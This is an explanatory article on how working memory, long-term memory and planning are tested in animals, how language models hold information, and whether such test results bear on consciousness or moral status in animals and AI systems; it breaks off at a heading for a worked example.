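# Tests of working memory, long-term memory and planning in animals, and their use on AI systems

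## The three capacities, and where a language model keeps information

Working memory, long-term memory and planning are capacities that psychologists described in people and then looked for in other animals. Animals cannot describe what they remember or intend, so researchers design tests in which an animal with the capacity should act differently from one without it. In one test, a monkey sees an object and, after a delay, must pick an object it has not seen. In another, experimenters watch whether a rat that has lost its taste for a food keeps pressing the lever that delivers it. More recently, researchers have given versions of these tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results matter outside the laboratory because some authors treat these capacities as thresholds for being conscious or for deserving moral concern.

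The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines memory in the broadest sense as any capacity that lets past experience shape behaviour. Nearly everything that learns has memory by that definition, so researchers test for narrower kinds.

### Short-term, working and reference memory

Short-term memory stores information for seconds to minutes, whether or not the person does anything with it. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* gives the example of someone who hears the nonsense word "blontestaping" and repeats it at once. This takes only short-term memory, and she cannot simply be reviving an old memory of the word because she has none. Working memory is a small store that keeps information active so that it can guide the current task. A shopper adding up prices in her head uses it to hold the running total while she adds the next item. *The Relation Between Attention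 and Memory* (Cowan, Bao and colleagues, 2023) puts the limit of the central part of working memory at about three to five unconnected items, or "chunks". A familiar date such as 1066 counts as one chunk even though it has four digits.

Psychologists do not agree on what "working memory" means. The Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?* (2016) summarises a survey in which Nelson Cowan found nine definitions in use, ranging from passive storage to active processing. Cowan and colleagues do not distinguish working memory from short-term storage, while others reserve the term for the part that depends on attention. A report of working memory in a crow or a chatbot may therefore mean little more than that it retained some information after the stimulus was gone, so the reader has to check what the task required.

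Distraction can help distinguish working memory from long-term memory. Carruthers (2014) points out in *Evolution of Working Memory* that working memory depends on attention, so a full distraction should erase it, whereas long-term memories fade at their usual rate. He also separates working memory from sensory short-term memory, a trace that survives for about two seconds without attention. For example, a person who notices a clock only at the third chime can still recall the first two. In one set of experiments, chimpanzees and baboons recalled random sequences of five or six positions. They usually finished within about two seconds, so a sensory trace could have been enough. But on some trials, a chimpanzee completed the sequence even after a loud disturbance in a neighbouring cage had interrupted it for several seconds. The experimenters took this as a sign of working memory, but Carruthers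 thinks it points to a longer-lasting form of memory.

Animal researchers also distinguish working memory from reference memory by how long the information stays useful. *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* (Funahashi, 2017) explains that working memory in this tradition holds what the animal needs for the current trial only, while reference memory holds what stays true across trials, sometimes for weeks or months. A commuter who uses the same car park every day needs reference memory for the way there and working memory for today's bay, which she could confuse with yesterday's.

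The radial maze, a platform with arms radiating from its centre, measures reference memory and working memory at once. In the version that *Spatial working memory deficits in GluA1 AMPA receptor subunit knockout mice* describes, experimenters put food in three of six arms and never in the other three. A mouse makes a reference memory error when it enters a never-baited arm, and a working memory error when it returns to an arm it has already emptied. *Learning spatial orientation tasks in the radial-maze and structural variation* notes that the animal must also discard its record of visited arms before the next trial, or the old record will mislead it. Mice that lack GluA1, a component of a brain receptor, perform normally in a water maze that tests reference memory but poorly in a T-shaped maze that tests working memory, so working memory can fail while reference memory remains intact.

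Researchers who test animals in mazes define working memory by what the information is useful for, while researchers who study humans define it by how the subject holds the information. A subject can therefore meet the first definition without meeting the second. Carruthers observes that rodents in radial mazes retain more items, over longer periods, than human working memory could hold. He compares them to a bus conductor who knows which of several dozen passengers have paid. The conductor is no longer actively holding the information but can easily retrieve it.

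### Memory for events, facts and skills

Long-term memory stores what is learned over a lifetime. Sources differ on how long information must be held to count as long-term memory. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* puts the minimum at about 20 seconds, but some of the working memory tasks that Funahashi describes use delays of minutes. The length of a delay therefore does not by itself show which kind of memory a test measures.

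The standard division is by content, as in these examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017). Remembering that one spoke at a conference in Budapest is episodic memory, memory of a particular past event. Remembering that Budapest is the capital of Hungary is semantic memory, or general knowledge. Remembering how to ride a bicycle is procedural memory, a skill that a person may use without being able to describe it.

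A harder case is an adult who knows that she visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because her parents told her later. Her memory is accurate and concerns an event in her own life, but it is semantic. Correct answers about the past are therefore weak evidence of episodic memory, and many psychologists also require the sense of living through the event again. Endel Tulving, who introduced the term, began in 1972 with a less demanding criterion, which was information about what happened, where and when. He later adopted one based on experience. Some philosophers instead require the rememberer to understand how the event relates to her present memory of it, which would rule out young children and most or all animals.

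Researchers who work with animals have mostly kept Tulving's earlier criterion because they can test it. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used the term "episodic-like memory" for behaviour which shows that an animal remembers what happened, where and when together, without claiming anything about the animal's experience.

### Reflex, habit and deliberation

The remaining capacity concerns how an animal chooses an action. A hand jerks back from a hot pan by reflex, which *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* describes as an innate response to a fixed class of stimuli. A driver who takes the turn towards the office on a Saturday acts from habit. She learned the turn by repetition in a stable setting and now makes it without thinking of her destination. Deliberation is choosing an action by first comparing the expected outcomes of several options.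 The driver deliberates if she finds the road closed and compares the bridge, which is shorter but probably jammed, with the ring road, which is longer but probably clear, before turning.

Deliberation takes time because it involves a search through possible future states, according to *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*. Habit is quick but inflexible. In *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) simulated rodents learning a T-shaped maze, and the simulated animals shifted from deliberation to habit as they learned. The same left turn can therefore come from deliberation early in training and from habit later, and an observer could not tell which from a film of the turn.

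Much of the animal literature uses the term "goal-directed action", which is a weaker notion than deliberation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes such actions as ones that an animal performs with a representation of the goal in memory. Under the working definition in *Hierarchical Action Control*, an action is goal-directed if it changes both when its causal link to the outcome changes and when the value of the outcome changes. A rat that stops pressing a lever once the food has lost its appeal meets the condition about value, but this doesn't show that it compared several options. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the experimenter fails to make the reward unattractive, a subject who keeps working for it will appear to be acting out of habit when it is still pursuing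 something it wants.

### Behaviour in place of report, and Morgan's canon

The usual definition of declarative memory, which covers events and facts, requires content that the subject could in principle bring to consciousness. It relies on a subject who can report what she remembers. An experimenter can ask a person whether she remembers an event or merely knows that it happened, but can't ask a rat, and has no independent access to what the rat experiences. Researchers instead work out what the animal would do if it had the capacity, set up a situation where it could do this, and try to rule out other explanations for its behavior.

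The rival explanation is usually associative learning, in which a link between two stimuli, or between an action and its result, grows stronger or weaker with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a cat in a puzzle box. The cat tries many things, opens the box by accident, and learns to open it quickly over repeated trials, because the successful movement has grown stronger and the others weaker. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan described how his own dog lifted a gate latch with its head by chance and escaped, and in time came to open the gate this way regularly. Someone who saw only the learned behavior might have concluded that the dog understood how the latch worked.

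In 1894 Morgan drew a rule from such cases, now known as Morgan's canon, that researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" can explain it. Most researchers today read the rule as a preference for simple explanations. But Morgan himself denied that an explanation must be simple to be true, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the canon. Some scholars take the rule as a guard against seeing human traits in animals.

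The simplicity reading is hard to apply because "simple" has several meanings, and they conflict. Suppose a chimpanzee solves a problem that people solve by causal reasoning. The explanation with the fewest mental processes is that the chimpanzee learned by association. But the explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes may be that it reasons causally, as its human relatives do, even though this credits it with an extra process. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss add that sceptics have to argue for their hypothesis like anyone else, rather than treat it as the default. Several philosophers would drop the canon altogether.

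A narrower version holds up better against these objections. If independent evidence shows that a species has a simple ability that would produce the behaviour, the experimenter should rule it out before claiming more. To do this, the experimenter has to know the simpler ways the subject could produce the behaviour. Researchers know these for animals from a long history of conditioning experiments, and for language models from engineering, because people built the mechanism and can describe its steps.

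### How a language model produces a word

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. During training, its developer adjusts billions of numbers in the function, called weights, until the predictions fit a vast body of writing, and then adjusts them further so that human or automatic graders rate its answers more highly. In ordinary use, a conversation does not change the weights, and many conversations use the same weights at once.

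A language model might be given the text "The key is in the blue jar. Anna wants the key, so she opens the" to continue. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. All the tokens must fit into the context window, which is the text the model can use while producing its next word. In current models, the window can often hold a long novel. Text that has dropped out of the window has no direct effect on the next word.

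The lists of numbers then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer an operation called attention lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it. The position of the final "the" produces a query, $q$, which is a list of numbers that works like a search term. Each position $j$ up to that point supplies a key, $k_j$, to match against the query, and a value, $v_j$, to pass on if the match is good. The model multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and adds up the values in those shares:

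$$a_j=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad \text{result}=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, they receive shares of about 79%, 11% and 11%. Attention is a weighted lookup that returns a blend of information from everything earlier in the text. In the earlier example, "blue" and "jar" could receive most of the weight. Each layer runs many such lookups in parallel, then transforms each position separately with a further calculation.

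At the top of the stack, the model turns the list at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, such as 60% for "blue", 30% for "jar" and the remaining 10% spread over thousands of others. Software then samples, or draws one token at random in these proportions. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so a tester learns rather little from asking it once.

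The software usually saves the keys and values it computes so that it does not have to compute them again. This cache lets later positions use intermediate results from earlier ones, even if those results never appear as words. But the software could delete the cache and rebuild it from the same text and weights, with only small rounding differences. Some models replace part of the attention with layers that carry forward a running summary of fixed size, and the text and weights determine that summary too.

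Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Given 17 × 24, a model may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408. It samples the trace token by token, just as it does the answer, and the trace stays in the context window while the model writes the answer. Companies often hide the trace from the user or show only a summary, and products differ in whether they keep it in the window for later turns. A tester who sees only questions and answers may be missing some of the text the answers depend on.

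An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the actions the model writes down, such as searching the web or editing a file. Many agents keep notes because long jobs outgrow the context window and each new session begins with a fresh one. For example, the model writes "the client wants invoices in euros", and the program saves the line to a file. The note can influence the model's next word only after the program copies it back into the window, perhaps days later, either automatically or because the model has written a search command.

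Information that shapes a model's answer can therefore lie in four places:

| Place | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer retrains or withdraws the model | The model uses them for every token; people with a copy can inspect the numbers but cannot read facts off them as from a page |
| Context window | Until the session ends, or until software cuts or summarises older text | The model, at every token; the company running it; the user, except for hidden instructions and hidden reasoning traces |
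| Internal activity during one computation | For the computation of one token; saved keys and values can last as long as the text behind them stays in the window | Later layers and, through the cache, later positions; researchers with access to the model's internals |
| External store, such as an agent's notes | Until a person or program deletes it | Anyone with access to the files; the model only after software copies the text into the context window |

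## What passing a test is taken to show

Suppose a crow sees a picture, waits a few seconds in front of a blank screen, and then pecks the same picture rather than a new one. One researcher may conclude that the crow has working memory, another that it is conscious, and a third that people owe it better treatment. Each conclusion depends on assumptions that the crow's choice cannot establish. A tester should therefore write down, before the first trial, what she would conclude from a pass and from a failure.

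In *What Matters for Moral Status*, a philosophical paper about robots, Danaher sorts such premises under three questions: which property gives a being moral status, what counts as evidence of that property, and how one gets from the evidence to the conclusion. Two people can agree that the crow remembered the picture and still disagree about any of these.

### Working memory as a sign of consciousness

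*In search for consciousness in animals* (Nieder, 2022) contains the most direct argument from a memory test to consciousness. Nieder, an animal physiologist, defines sensory consciousness as awareness of what one perceives, together with the ability to report it. He starts by assuming that complex behaviour does not require consciousness unless there is good reason to think it does, because people drive to work while barely aware of most of what they are doing, and a severed octopus arm still reacts to harmful stimuli.

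Nieder wants an indicator that meets four criteria. It should be diagnostic, which he explains as "necessary (but maybe not sufficient)" for consciousness. It should be foundational, in that more complex forms of consciousness could also include it. It should be concrete enough for rigorous study, and accessible to standard behavioural tests in many species. He settles on working memory and voluntary attention, and his reasoning runs roughly like this:

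1. Consciousness in any animal shares its basic characteristics with consciousness in people.
2. In people, the contents of working memory are conscious, and voluntary attention selects among them.
3. Some animals pass tests of both capacities, and unconscious association does not explain how.
4. Those animals are therefore conscious of at least some of what they perceive.

Nieder relies on delayed matching tests like the crow's for working memory, and on a cueing task for voluntary attention. In the cueing task, the subject has to spot a target that appears on one side of a screen. A flash where the target is about to appear draws attention automatically. An arrow in the centre of the screen helps only if the subject has learned what it means and shifts its attention accordingly. If the subject finds the target faster on the side where the arrow points, Nieder counts this as voluntary attention.

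| Group | Working memory | Voluntary attention | Nieder's verdict on consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Present |
| Birds | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Present |
| Reptiles | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Amphibians | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Bony fish | Partial evidence | Partial evidence | Perhaps a rudimentary form in some species |
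| Insects | Strong evidence, from honeybees | No evidence | Honeybees are the best candidates, but a conclusion is premature |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

"No evidence" of a skill often means that nobody has tested for it. According to Nieder, researchers have not trained reptiles or octopuses on the strict form of these tasks, or given honeybees the version with an informative central cue. He argues that skills nobody has found after decades of intensive research are most likely absent. This is a fair argument when researchers have looked for a skill and not found it, but it is much weaker for animals they have not tested.

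The conclusion about fish is also less well supported than it appears in the table, because the two pieces of evidence come from different species. Zebrafish managed delayed matching over three or four seconds, but only in one set-up, at about 70% correct, and for a limited number of sessions. Archerfish reacted faster to targets on the cued side, but the timing of the effect looked partly like automatic attention, and none of the four archerfish in another study learned delayed matching. Nieder's rationale is that animals with both capacities are conscious. Chickens have shown both, but no fish species has yet done so.

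### From "necessary for consciousness" to "sign of consciousness"

Nieder's first criterion does not support his conclusion. If working memory is necessary for consciousness, an animal without it is not conscious, but an animal with it may still not be conscious. Nieder compares working memory to cells, whose presence he calls diagnostic of life, but raw meat also has cells. To conclude that an animal that passes a working memory test is conscious, he needs the converse premise, that no creature could have working memory without being conscious.

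A little probability shows how much depends on the converse. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that an animal is conscious, and let $q$ be the probability that an animal would have working memory if it were not conscious. Suppose also that working memory really is necessary, so that every conscious animal has it. The probability that an animal with working memory is conscious is then

$$P(\text{conscious}\mid\text{working memory})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

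If an animal starts with a 30% probability of being conscious, finding working memory raises that probability to only about 32% when unconscious animals would nearly always have it too ($q=0.9$), but to about 81% when they would rarely have it ($q=0.1$). Both calculations assume that consciousness requires working memory, so the difference comes entirely from $q$.

For an animal that lacks working memory, the same assumption brings the probability down to zero. But an animal can fail a test and still have the capacity being tested. Dung (2022) gives failures less weight than passes in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, a philosophical paper that sets out criteria for such tests. An animal may fail because it is not clever enough for the task, or because its natural behaviour is too unlike ours, and neither would show that it feels nothing.

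### What people can do without awareness

One way to estimate $q$ is to see what creatures can do when they are almost certainly unaware. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of whether fish feel pain, Mason and Lavery (2022) collect results from plants and single-celled organisms, from spinal cords cut off from the brain, from mammals and birds without a working cerebrum, and from people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unable to see a stimulus. They argue that a response is poor evidence of feeling if any of these can produce it. This rules out many responses as good evidence. Rats without a cerebrum lick an injury, cry out and attack. Cats in a similar condition learned which of two tones predicted a shock, and learned the reverse when the experimenters swapped the tones.

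Working memory is one of the few candidates that Mason and Lavery keep, mainly because of evidence from blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but they can still steer a hand round an obstacle there, or open finger and thumb to fit an object they are about to grasp. In the patient studies that Mason and Lavery review, both abilities disappeared when experimenters showed the object and then made the patient wait two seconds before reaching. They report a similar loss in "numbsense", where patients feel nothing on part of the body but can still respond correctly to a touch there if they do so at once.

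These results fit the converse premise fairly well, since information the patient is unaware of guides an immediate movement but does not last long enough to guide a later one. But the injury may cut the signal off from both awareness and memory, without memory depending on awareness. In that case, a patient's failure after the delay shows what the damaged pathway can carry but doesn't settle what an intact brain could store unconsciously.

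Other experiments show that subjects can link events across a gap in time without being aware of them. In trace conditioning, a signal ends before the event it predicts begins, so the subject has to connect the two across the gap. Dung cites experiments from the 1990s which suggested that people learn this only if they consciously perceive the stimuli. Mason and Lavery list later evidence against that view, including learning in sleeping people and in guinea pigs without a cerebrum. Macaques with damage to the visual cortex learned to associate juice with a cue that appeared in the blind part of their visual field. Nieder can reply that a learned association across a gap isn't working memory, and he himself insists that a delay alone doesn't prove that an animal used working memory. But testers would then need to show that the animal was holding the particular item in mind and had not simply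 learned a link.

The strongest evidence against Nieder's premise that working memory requires consciousness would come from healthy people who hold an unseen image in working memory. An experimenter could flash a tilted line too briefly for anyone to notice, wait several seconds, and ask volunteers to guess which way it leaned. If they beat chance, working memory does not always need consciousness. Nieder acknowledges that the premise is disputed and cites contrary discussions by Soto and colleagues (2011), Trübutschek and colleagues (2017) and others, as well as a 2022 review and meta-analysis of unconscious visual working memory by Gambarota and colleagues. Such experiments are hard to interpret because volunteers who report seeing nothing may have glimpsed something, or may have seen the line and forgotten it before anyone asked. A longer delay makes forgetting more likely.

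By Dung's standard, one solid case of unconscious working memory in people would greatly weaken the case for inferring consciousness from working memory in animals. The usual argument for animal minds is that similar effects probably have similar causes. If people always need consciousness for a certain behaviour, it is simpler to suppose that an animal that behaves the same way is conscious too. But if people can sometimes do it unconsciously, the behaviour has two known causes, and in the animal it may only ever have the unconscious one. Dung leaves room for the weaker claim that consciousness makes the behaviour faster or more accurate, in which case a tester could look for the extra speed or accuracy.

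An experiment by Ben-Haim and colleagues on people and rhesus monkeys suggests how a test could be more convincing. A cue always appeared on the opposite side from the target, so subjects who noticed the pattern could look the other way. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, people and monkeys found the target faster than they did with an uninformative cue. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, both were slower, and the people reported not seeing it. Dung regards this reversal as the strongest kind of behavioural evidence, because conscious and unconscious processing have opposite effects on performance. He also notes the objection that a longer cue is a stronger signal, and proposes keeping the duration constant and hiding the cue on some trials by showing a second image straight after it (masking).

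Even a perfect version of the crow's test would not show whether the animal has feelings such as pain, which many people care about most. Mason and Lavery point out that working memory tasks normally use neutral pictures or sounds. Success could at best show that the animal is aware of what it sees or hears. The ability to feel pain is separate, since some people cannot feel pain yet see, hear and taste normally. Mason and Lavery would adapt memory tests to include a feeling, for example by checking whether an animal can pick out which of two smells it met while hungry. Without such a change, a pass on a picture test is of very little use to an animal welfare committee.

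### Indicators that add up

Nieder looks for a minimum that every conscious animal must meet. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, reject the idea of a hard threshold and list six indicators:

- goal-directed behaviour, and learning that uses a model of the surroundings
- anatomy and physiology suited to combining information from several senses
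- performance on perceptual measurements, and metacognition, or knowledge of one's own mental states
- episodic memory
- susceptibility to illusions, and to images that flip between two appearances
- certain kinds of visual and spatial behaviour

Pennartz and colleagues do not include working memory, Nieder's chief indicator, among their indicators of consciousness. Their choice reflects their view that consciousness gives an animal a survey of its whole situation, through several senses at once, which it uses to make complex decisions. They count goal-directed behaviour as evidence of consciousness because they think it depends on this survey. A reader who doubts that consciousness has this function has much less reason to count goal-directed behaviour as a sign of it.

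Pennartz and colleagues treat no single indicator as decisive. They combine the scores into a graded overall judgement, which they compare to the Glasgow Coma Scale, where clinicians add up scores for eye opening, speech and movement in patients who do not respond normally. They also allow that a being that fails the criteria might still be conscious. Their approach describes the honeybee better than Nieder's, which leaves it awkwardly between two indicators.

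Nieder doubts that the abilities on such a list together show consciousness if each can operate without it. This is too strong as a general rule, because several weak clues can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose each of three indicators is twice as likely in a conscious creature as in an unconscious one. If they are independent, finding all three multiplies the odds by eight, which raises a 20% chance of consciousness to about 67%. If one unconscious process produces all three, the second and third add nothing, and the chance rises only to about 33%.

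Dung proposes checking whether the indicators of consciousness occur together. If consciousness underlies several abilities, they should tend to occur in the same species, and they should appear and disappear together when an experimenter makes the same stimulus visible on some trials and invisible on others. Without such comparisons, it is easy to overrate a long list of passes from separate experiments.

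Machines are even harder to score. In 2019, before the current generation of chatbots, Pennartz and colleagues judged that neither deep neural networks nor agile robots showed signs of consciousness. They were also unsure whether goal-directed behaviour would be as good an indicator in machines as in animals. They recommended studying a machine over a long period and in many situations, as biologists study animals, rather than through a short conversation like the Turing test. The aim would be to see whether it improvises and solves problems unprompted.

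### Memory, anticipation and the amount of suffering

Memory tests can also matter to welfare when animals are already assumed to be conscious. In *Anticipation and Memory as Criteria for Special Welfare Consideration*, the psychologist Lea (2001) asks why some animals might deserve more protection than others, given that all of them can suffer. He notes that a person facing a painful operation may dread it for weeks, suffer the pain, and later relive it, so that every hurt is multiplied by three, and perhaps by much more. An animal that could neither anticipate nor recall pain would suffer only while it lasted.

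Lea then considers which kinds of memory could have this effect. Knowing how to balance along a branch has little to do with suffering. Knowing that knives hurt is not obviously painful either, but remembering a particular time a knife hurt you may well be. He also separates recognition from recall, using the example of a dog that once flushed a rabbit out of a hedge. If the dog remembers the rabbit only when it passes the hedge, its owner could spare it bad memories by keeping it away from reminders. That wouldn't work if the dog can also recall the rabbit while lying by the fire. Few standard tests distinguish these kinds of memory, and an animal's performance after a ten-second delay in front of a screen is almost no evidence of whether it dwells on bad memories.

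Lea concluded in 2001 that the evidence gave no safe way to rank birds and mammals by memory. Pigeons remembered how to classify hundreds of slides for years, and grey squirrels may keep track of about 3,000 food stores over a winter. Differences in memory seemed to depend on an animal's way of life rather than on how closely it was related to humans. He therefore advised against reminding any bird or mammal of painful events.

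Lea found somewhat better grounds for a distinction in anticipation. He looked for animals that could expect something that had happened only to others, because an expectation based on an animal's own past is hard to separate from memory. In one experiment, chimpanzees learned one of two roles in a cooperative task with a human partner, and three of the four switched at once when the experimenters reversed the roles. Rhesus macaques could learn either role but did not switch spontaneously. Lea concluded that great apes deserve very special consideration, but added that other species might turn out to deserve as much. Switching roles falls well short of showing that an animal can dread pain, and he admits that the interpretation of such studies is contentious.

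Memory and anticipation can also reduce suffering. A patient who remembers that the last injection was over quickly, or who expects the pain to stop tomorrow, may find it easier to bear, while an animal that cannot look ahead lacks this comfort. Lea's multiplier can therefore be less than one. It also has no effect on a system that feels nothing, so even a perfect record of that system's past would add no suffering. Lea could assume that his animals felt pain, but nobody can yet assume this of an AI agent with a long file of notes, which limits how far his argument applies to the agent.

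### Planning as evidence of desire or agency

Other authors focus more on whether a being wants things than on whether it feels. The philosopher Gary Varner looks for desires in animals by testing for practical reasoning, or working out how to achieve an end. A moth can fly towards a lamp without reasoning, but a rat that finds its usual path blocked and takes an untried route to the same food gives better evidence that it wants the food and has some grasp of how to get it. On this approach, tests of planning and goal-directed action bear directly on whether an animal has interests that others can frustrate.

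The same idea appears in the debate about AI. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that some AI systems may realistically become moral patients, beings that matter for their own sake, by around 2035. They offer two routes to this conclusion, each with a premise about ethics and a premise about machines:

| Route | Premise about ethics | Premise about machines |
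|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Consciousness is enough to make a being a moral patient | Certain computational features are enough for consciousness, and some near-future systems will have them |
| Robust agency | Robust agency is enough to make a being a moral patient | Certain forms of planning, reasoning or action selection are enough for robust agency, and some near-future systems will have them |

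Long and colleagues claim only that each of these premises has a realistic chance of being true, and that companies should prepare accordingly. A successful planning test would support part of one premise in the second row. It would not show that the planning was of the right form, and it could not show that agency matters morally without feeling. Many ethicists deny that it does. Mason and Lavery quote David DeGrazia, who holds that only sentient beings have interests and only beings with interests have moral status. On this view, a machine that feels nothing has no moral status, however well it plans.

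The same result can support different conclusions. Pennartz and colleagues would treat goal-directed behaviour as one of six signs of consciousness, whereas someone who follows the agency route would treat planning as morally relevant in its own right. A report that an AI system "passed a planning test used in animal research" should say which of these conclusions the result is meant to support, if either.

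Long and colleagues also explain why a tester can't just err on the side of caution. They think overlooking suffering in animals is usually far worse than seeing it where there is none, but that both mistakes could be serious with AI systems. If AI systems matter morally, companies could be harming them in vast numbers, since a company can run many copies of a trained model. If people wrongly treat AI systems as mattering, they might divert resources from humans and animals in need, or give the systems legal and political rights that the systems could use against human interests.

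### From people to systems built differently

In people, memory and planning tend to go together with consciousness, and every argument so far extends that connection to something else. This is risky when the other thing works differently. Someone who can multiply four-digit numbers in her head almost certainly has a good memory for digits and years of practice, but a pocket calculator multiplies them faster and has neither. The skill goes with memory and practice in people because of how people do arithmetic.

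Even in comparisons between animals, it is unclear what another species must share with humans to count as conscious. Theories of consciousness often name both a function, such as sharing information across the brain, and a structure that carries it out. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, note that a distantly related species may have one without the other. They cite Descartes, who linked the unity of consciousness to the pineal gland. Many animals have this gland, but he still denied that they were conscious because he thought they lacked the general reasoning that went with consciousness in people. If he had treated the gland as the deciding feature, he would have concluded that these animals were conscious.

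Birds are the best case for inferring consciousness from function rather than brain structure. They lack the layered cortex of mammals, and their line separated from ours about 320 million years ago. Yet Nieder reports that crows pass memory tests and that their brain activity, much like that of monkeys, tracks whether they reported seeing a faint stimulus. He concludes that evolution can produce consciousness with different anatomy. This is reasonable, though crows and monkeys share neurons, bodies that can suffer injury, and a history of natural selection. For Dung, the strength of any such comparison depends on how close the behaviour is and how similar the creatures are overall. He wants more striking evidence for an insect than for a mammal, and he thinks that tests of machines face a higher bar than tests of animals, since we share no ancestry with machines and engineers can build one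 to pass almost any test.

Shevlin (2021), in *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?*, thinks it would help to look inside the machine. Under his "cognitive equivalence strategy", an artificial system counts as a moral patient to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with animals that already count as moral patients. According to Danaher, the mechanisms Shevlin mentions include working memory, episodic memory and "mental time travel", the ability to relive the past and imagine the future. Shevlin worries that engineers could build a system to produce the right behaviour and little else. He also imagines a sea slug that behaves as if in pain through simple mechanisms in its skin, which most people would hesitate to say suffers.

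Danaher defends behaviour as the better evidence. He argues that people already judge one another by what they do. Some people with hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up in the brain, lack common brain structures but behave fairly normally, and he thinks nobody should discount them because of a scan. He also argues that dismissing the slug because of its simple wiring assumes the very thing in dispute, and that people can game any test, including tests of brain activity. His replies show that a strange mechanism doesn't by itself rule out a mind, but they help much less when the mechanism is known and explains the test result without any of the capacities in question. Danaher recommends diverse and robust criteria to protect against gaming, which would in practice bring him fairly close to Shevlin.

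A language model can pass a delayed matching test without using anything like human working memory, because it may have looked up the sample in its context window. Nieder's argument would then not apply, even if the score were perfect. The argument relies on a small, easily disrupted store that depends on attention, because people are aware of what that store contains. To apply the argument to a model, a tester must first remove the sample from the text and then show that whatever still carries the information works like the human store in the respects that matter. Researchers who study consciousness in people have not yet agreed on what those respects are.

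## Running a delayed matching test with animals

In a delayed matching test, the experimenter shows an animal, such as a crow, a sample picture, removes it, waits, and then gives the crow food for choosing the option that matches. In a delayed non-matching test, the crow gets food for choosing the other option. Paule, Bushnell and colleagues (1998) explain in *Symposium Overview*, a collection of talks on using these tests to study drugs, toxins and disease, that two pictures are enough if the experimenter picks the sample at random on every trial. The crow can learn the rule once and keep it in reference memory, but because the sample changes unpredictably, it has to remember something about the sample during each delay.

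An animal that chooses the matching picture after the delay could be using a memory of the first picture, but it could also be using a plan to peck on the left or a fading sense of familiarity. Much of the design of a trial is meant to distinguish between these possibilities.

### One trial from start to finish

Training usually begins with no delay. The sample stays on the screen while two options appear below it, and the crow earns food by pecking the one that matches. Once the crow does this reliably, the experimenter removes the sample when the options appear, and later adds a delay between the two. Paule and colleagues suggest including all three kinds of trial in the final test, because errors mean different things in each. A crow that errs while the sample is still visible may not be able to tell the pictures apart. If it errs as soon as the sample disappears, it may never have stored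 the sample in memory. If it errs more often as the delay gets longer, it is probably forgetting the sample.

The experimenter also has to decide how many different samples to use. If the same two pictures are used all day, both become familiar, and the crow has to remember which one it saw most recently. If every trial uses new objects, the crow has seen only one of the options before. This avoids confusion from earlier trials, but it also lets the crow choose the familiar object without having kept it in mind during the delay. A small repeated set is therefore better for testing working memory, and new objects are better for testing recognition.

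A low score at a single delay could come from forgetting, inattention or lack of hunger, so the experimenter needs at least two delays, preferably mixed in random order so that the animal cannot tell how long it will have to wait. Some laboratories let the computer adjust the delay to the animal's performance during the session. Others add distractors, such as irrelevant pictures during the delay. Bizon, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing cognitive aging of working memory and executive function in animal models*, point out that tests for people often require them to rearrange information or resist distraction. This can be impractical with animals, so experimenters often lengthen the delay instead. But a longer delay also makes the animal more likely to rely on long-term memory, so it is not a good substitute for a distractor.

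Whether to reward matching or non-matching depends partly on what the animal prefers before training. Rats and mice in a T-shaped maze tend to enter the arm they did not enter last time, which Bizon and colleagues attribute to a natural preference for novelty. Non-matching rewards this tendency, so it is convenient for studying brain damage, where the experimenter wants animals to learn quickly. It is less suitable for showing that an animal follows a rule, because an animal that simply prefers new things will pass. Experimenters can guard against this by training one group on matching and another on non-matching, since a preference for novelty alone would produce a high score on non-matching and a score below chance on matching.

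After a correct choice the crow gets food, and after an error the screen usually goes dark for a while. Animals often keep choosing the same side, since this still gets them food on about half of the trials. The experimenter can discourage this by repeating a failed trial until the animal switches sides, but only the first attempt should count toward its score. She should also put the matching option on each side equally often, in an unpredictable order, and make sure that neither she nor the smell of the food gives away the answer.

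The sample should then change unpredictably for the next trial. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, about 20 bees learned to match patterns of two or three dots. The experimenters swapped the sides every ten minutes and kept each sample in place for twenty. Swapping prevents a lasting preference for one side, but a bee that makes several visits in ten minutes could choose whatever was rewarded last time. The Y-shaped maze in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* is safer because the rewarded arm changed at random from one visit to the next.

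### A worked example

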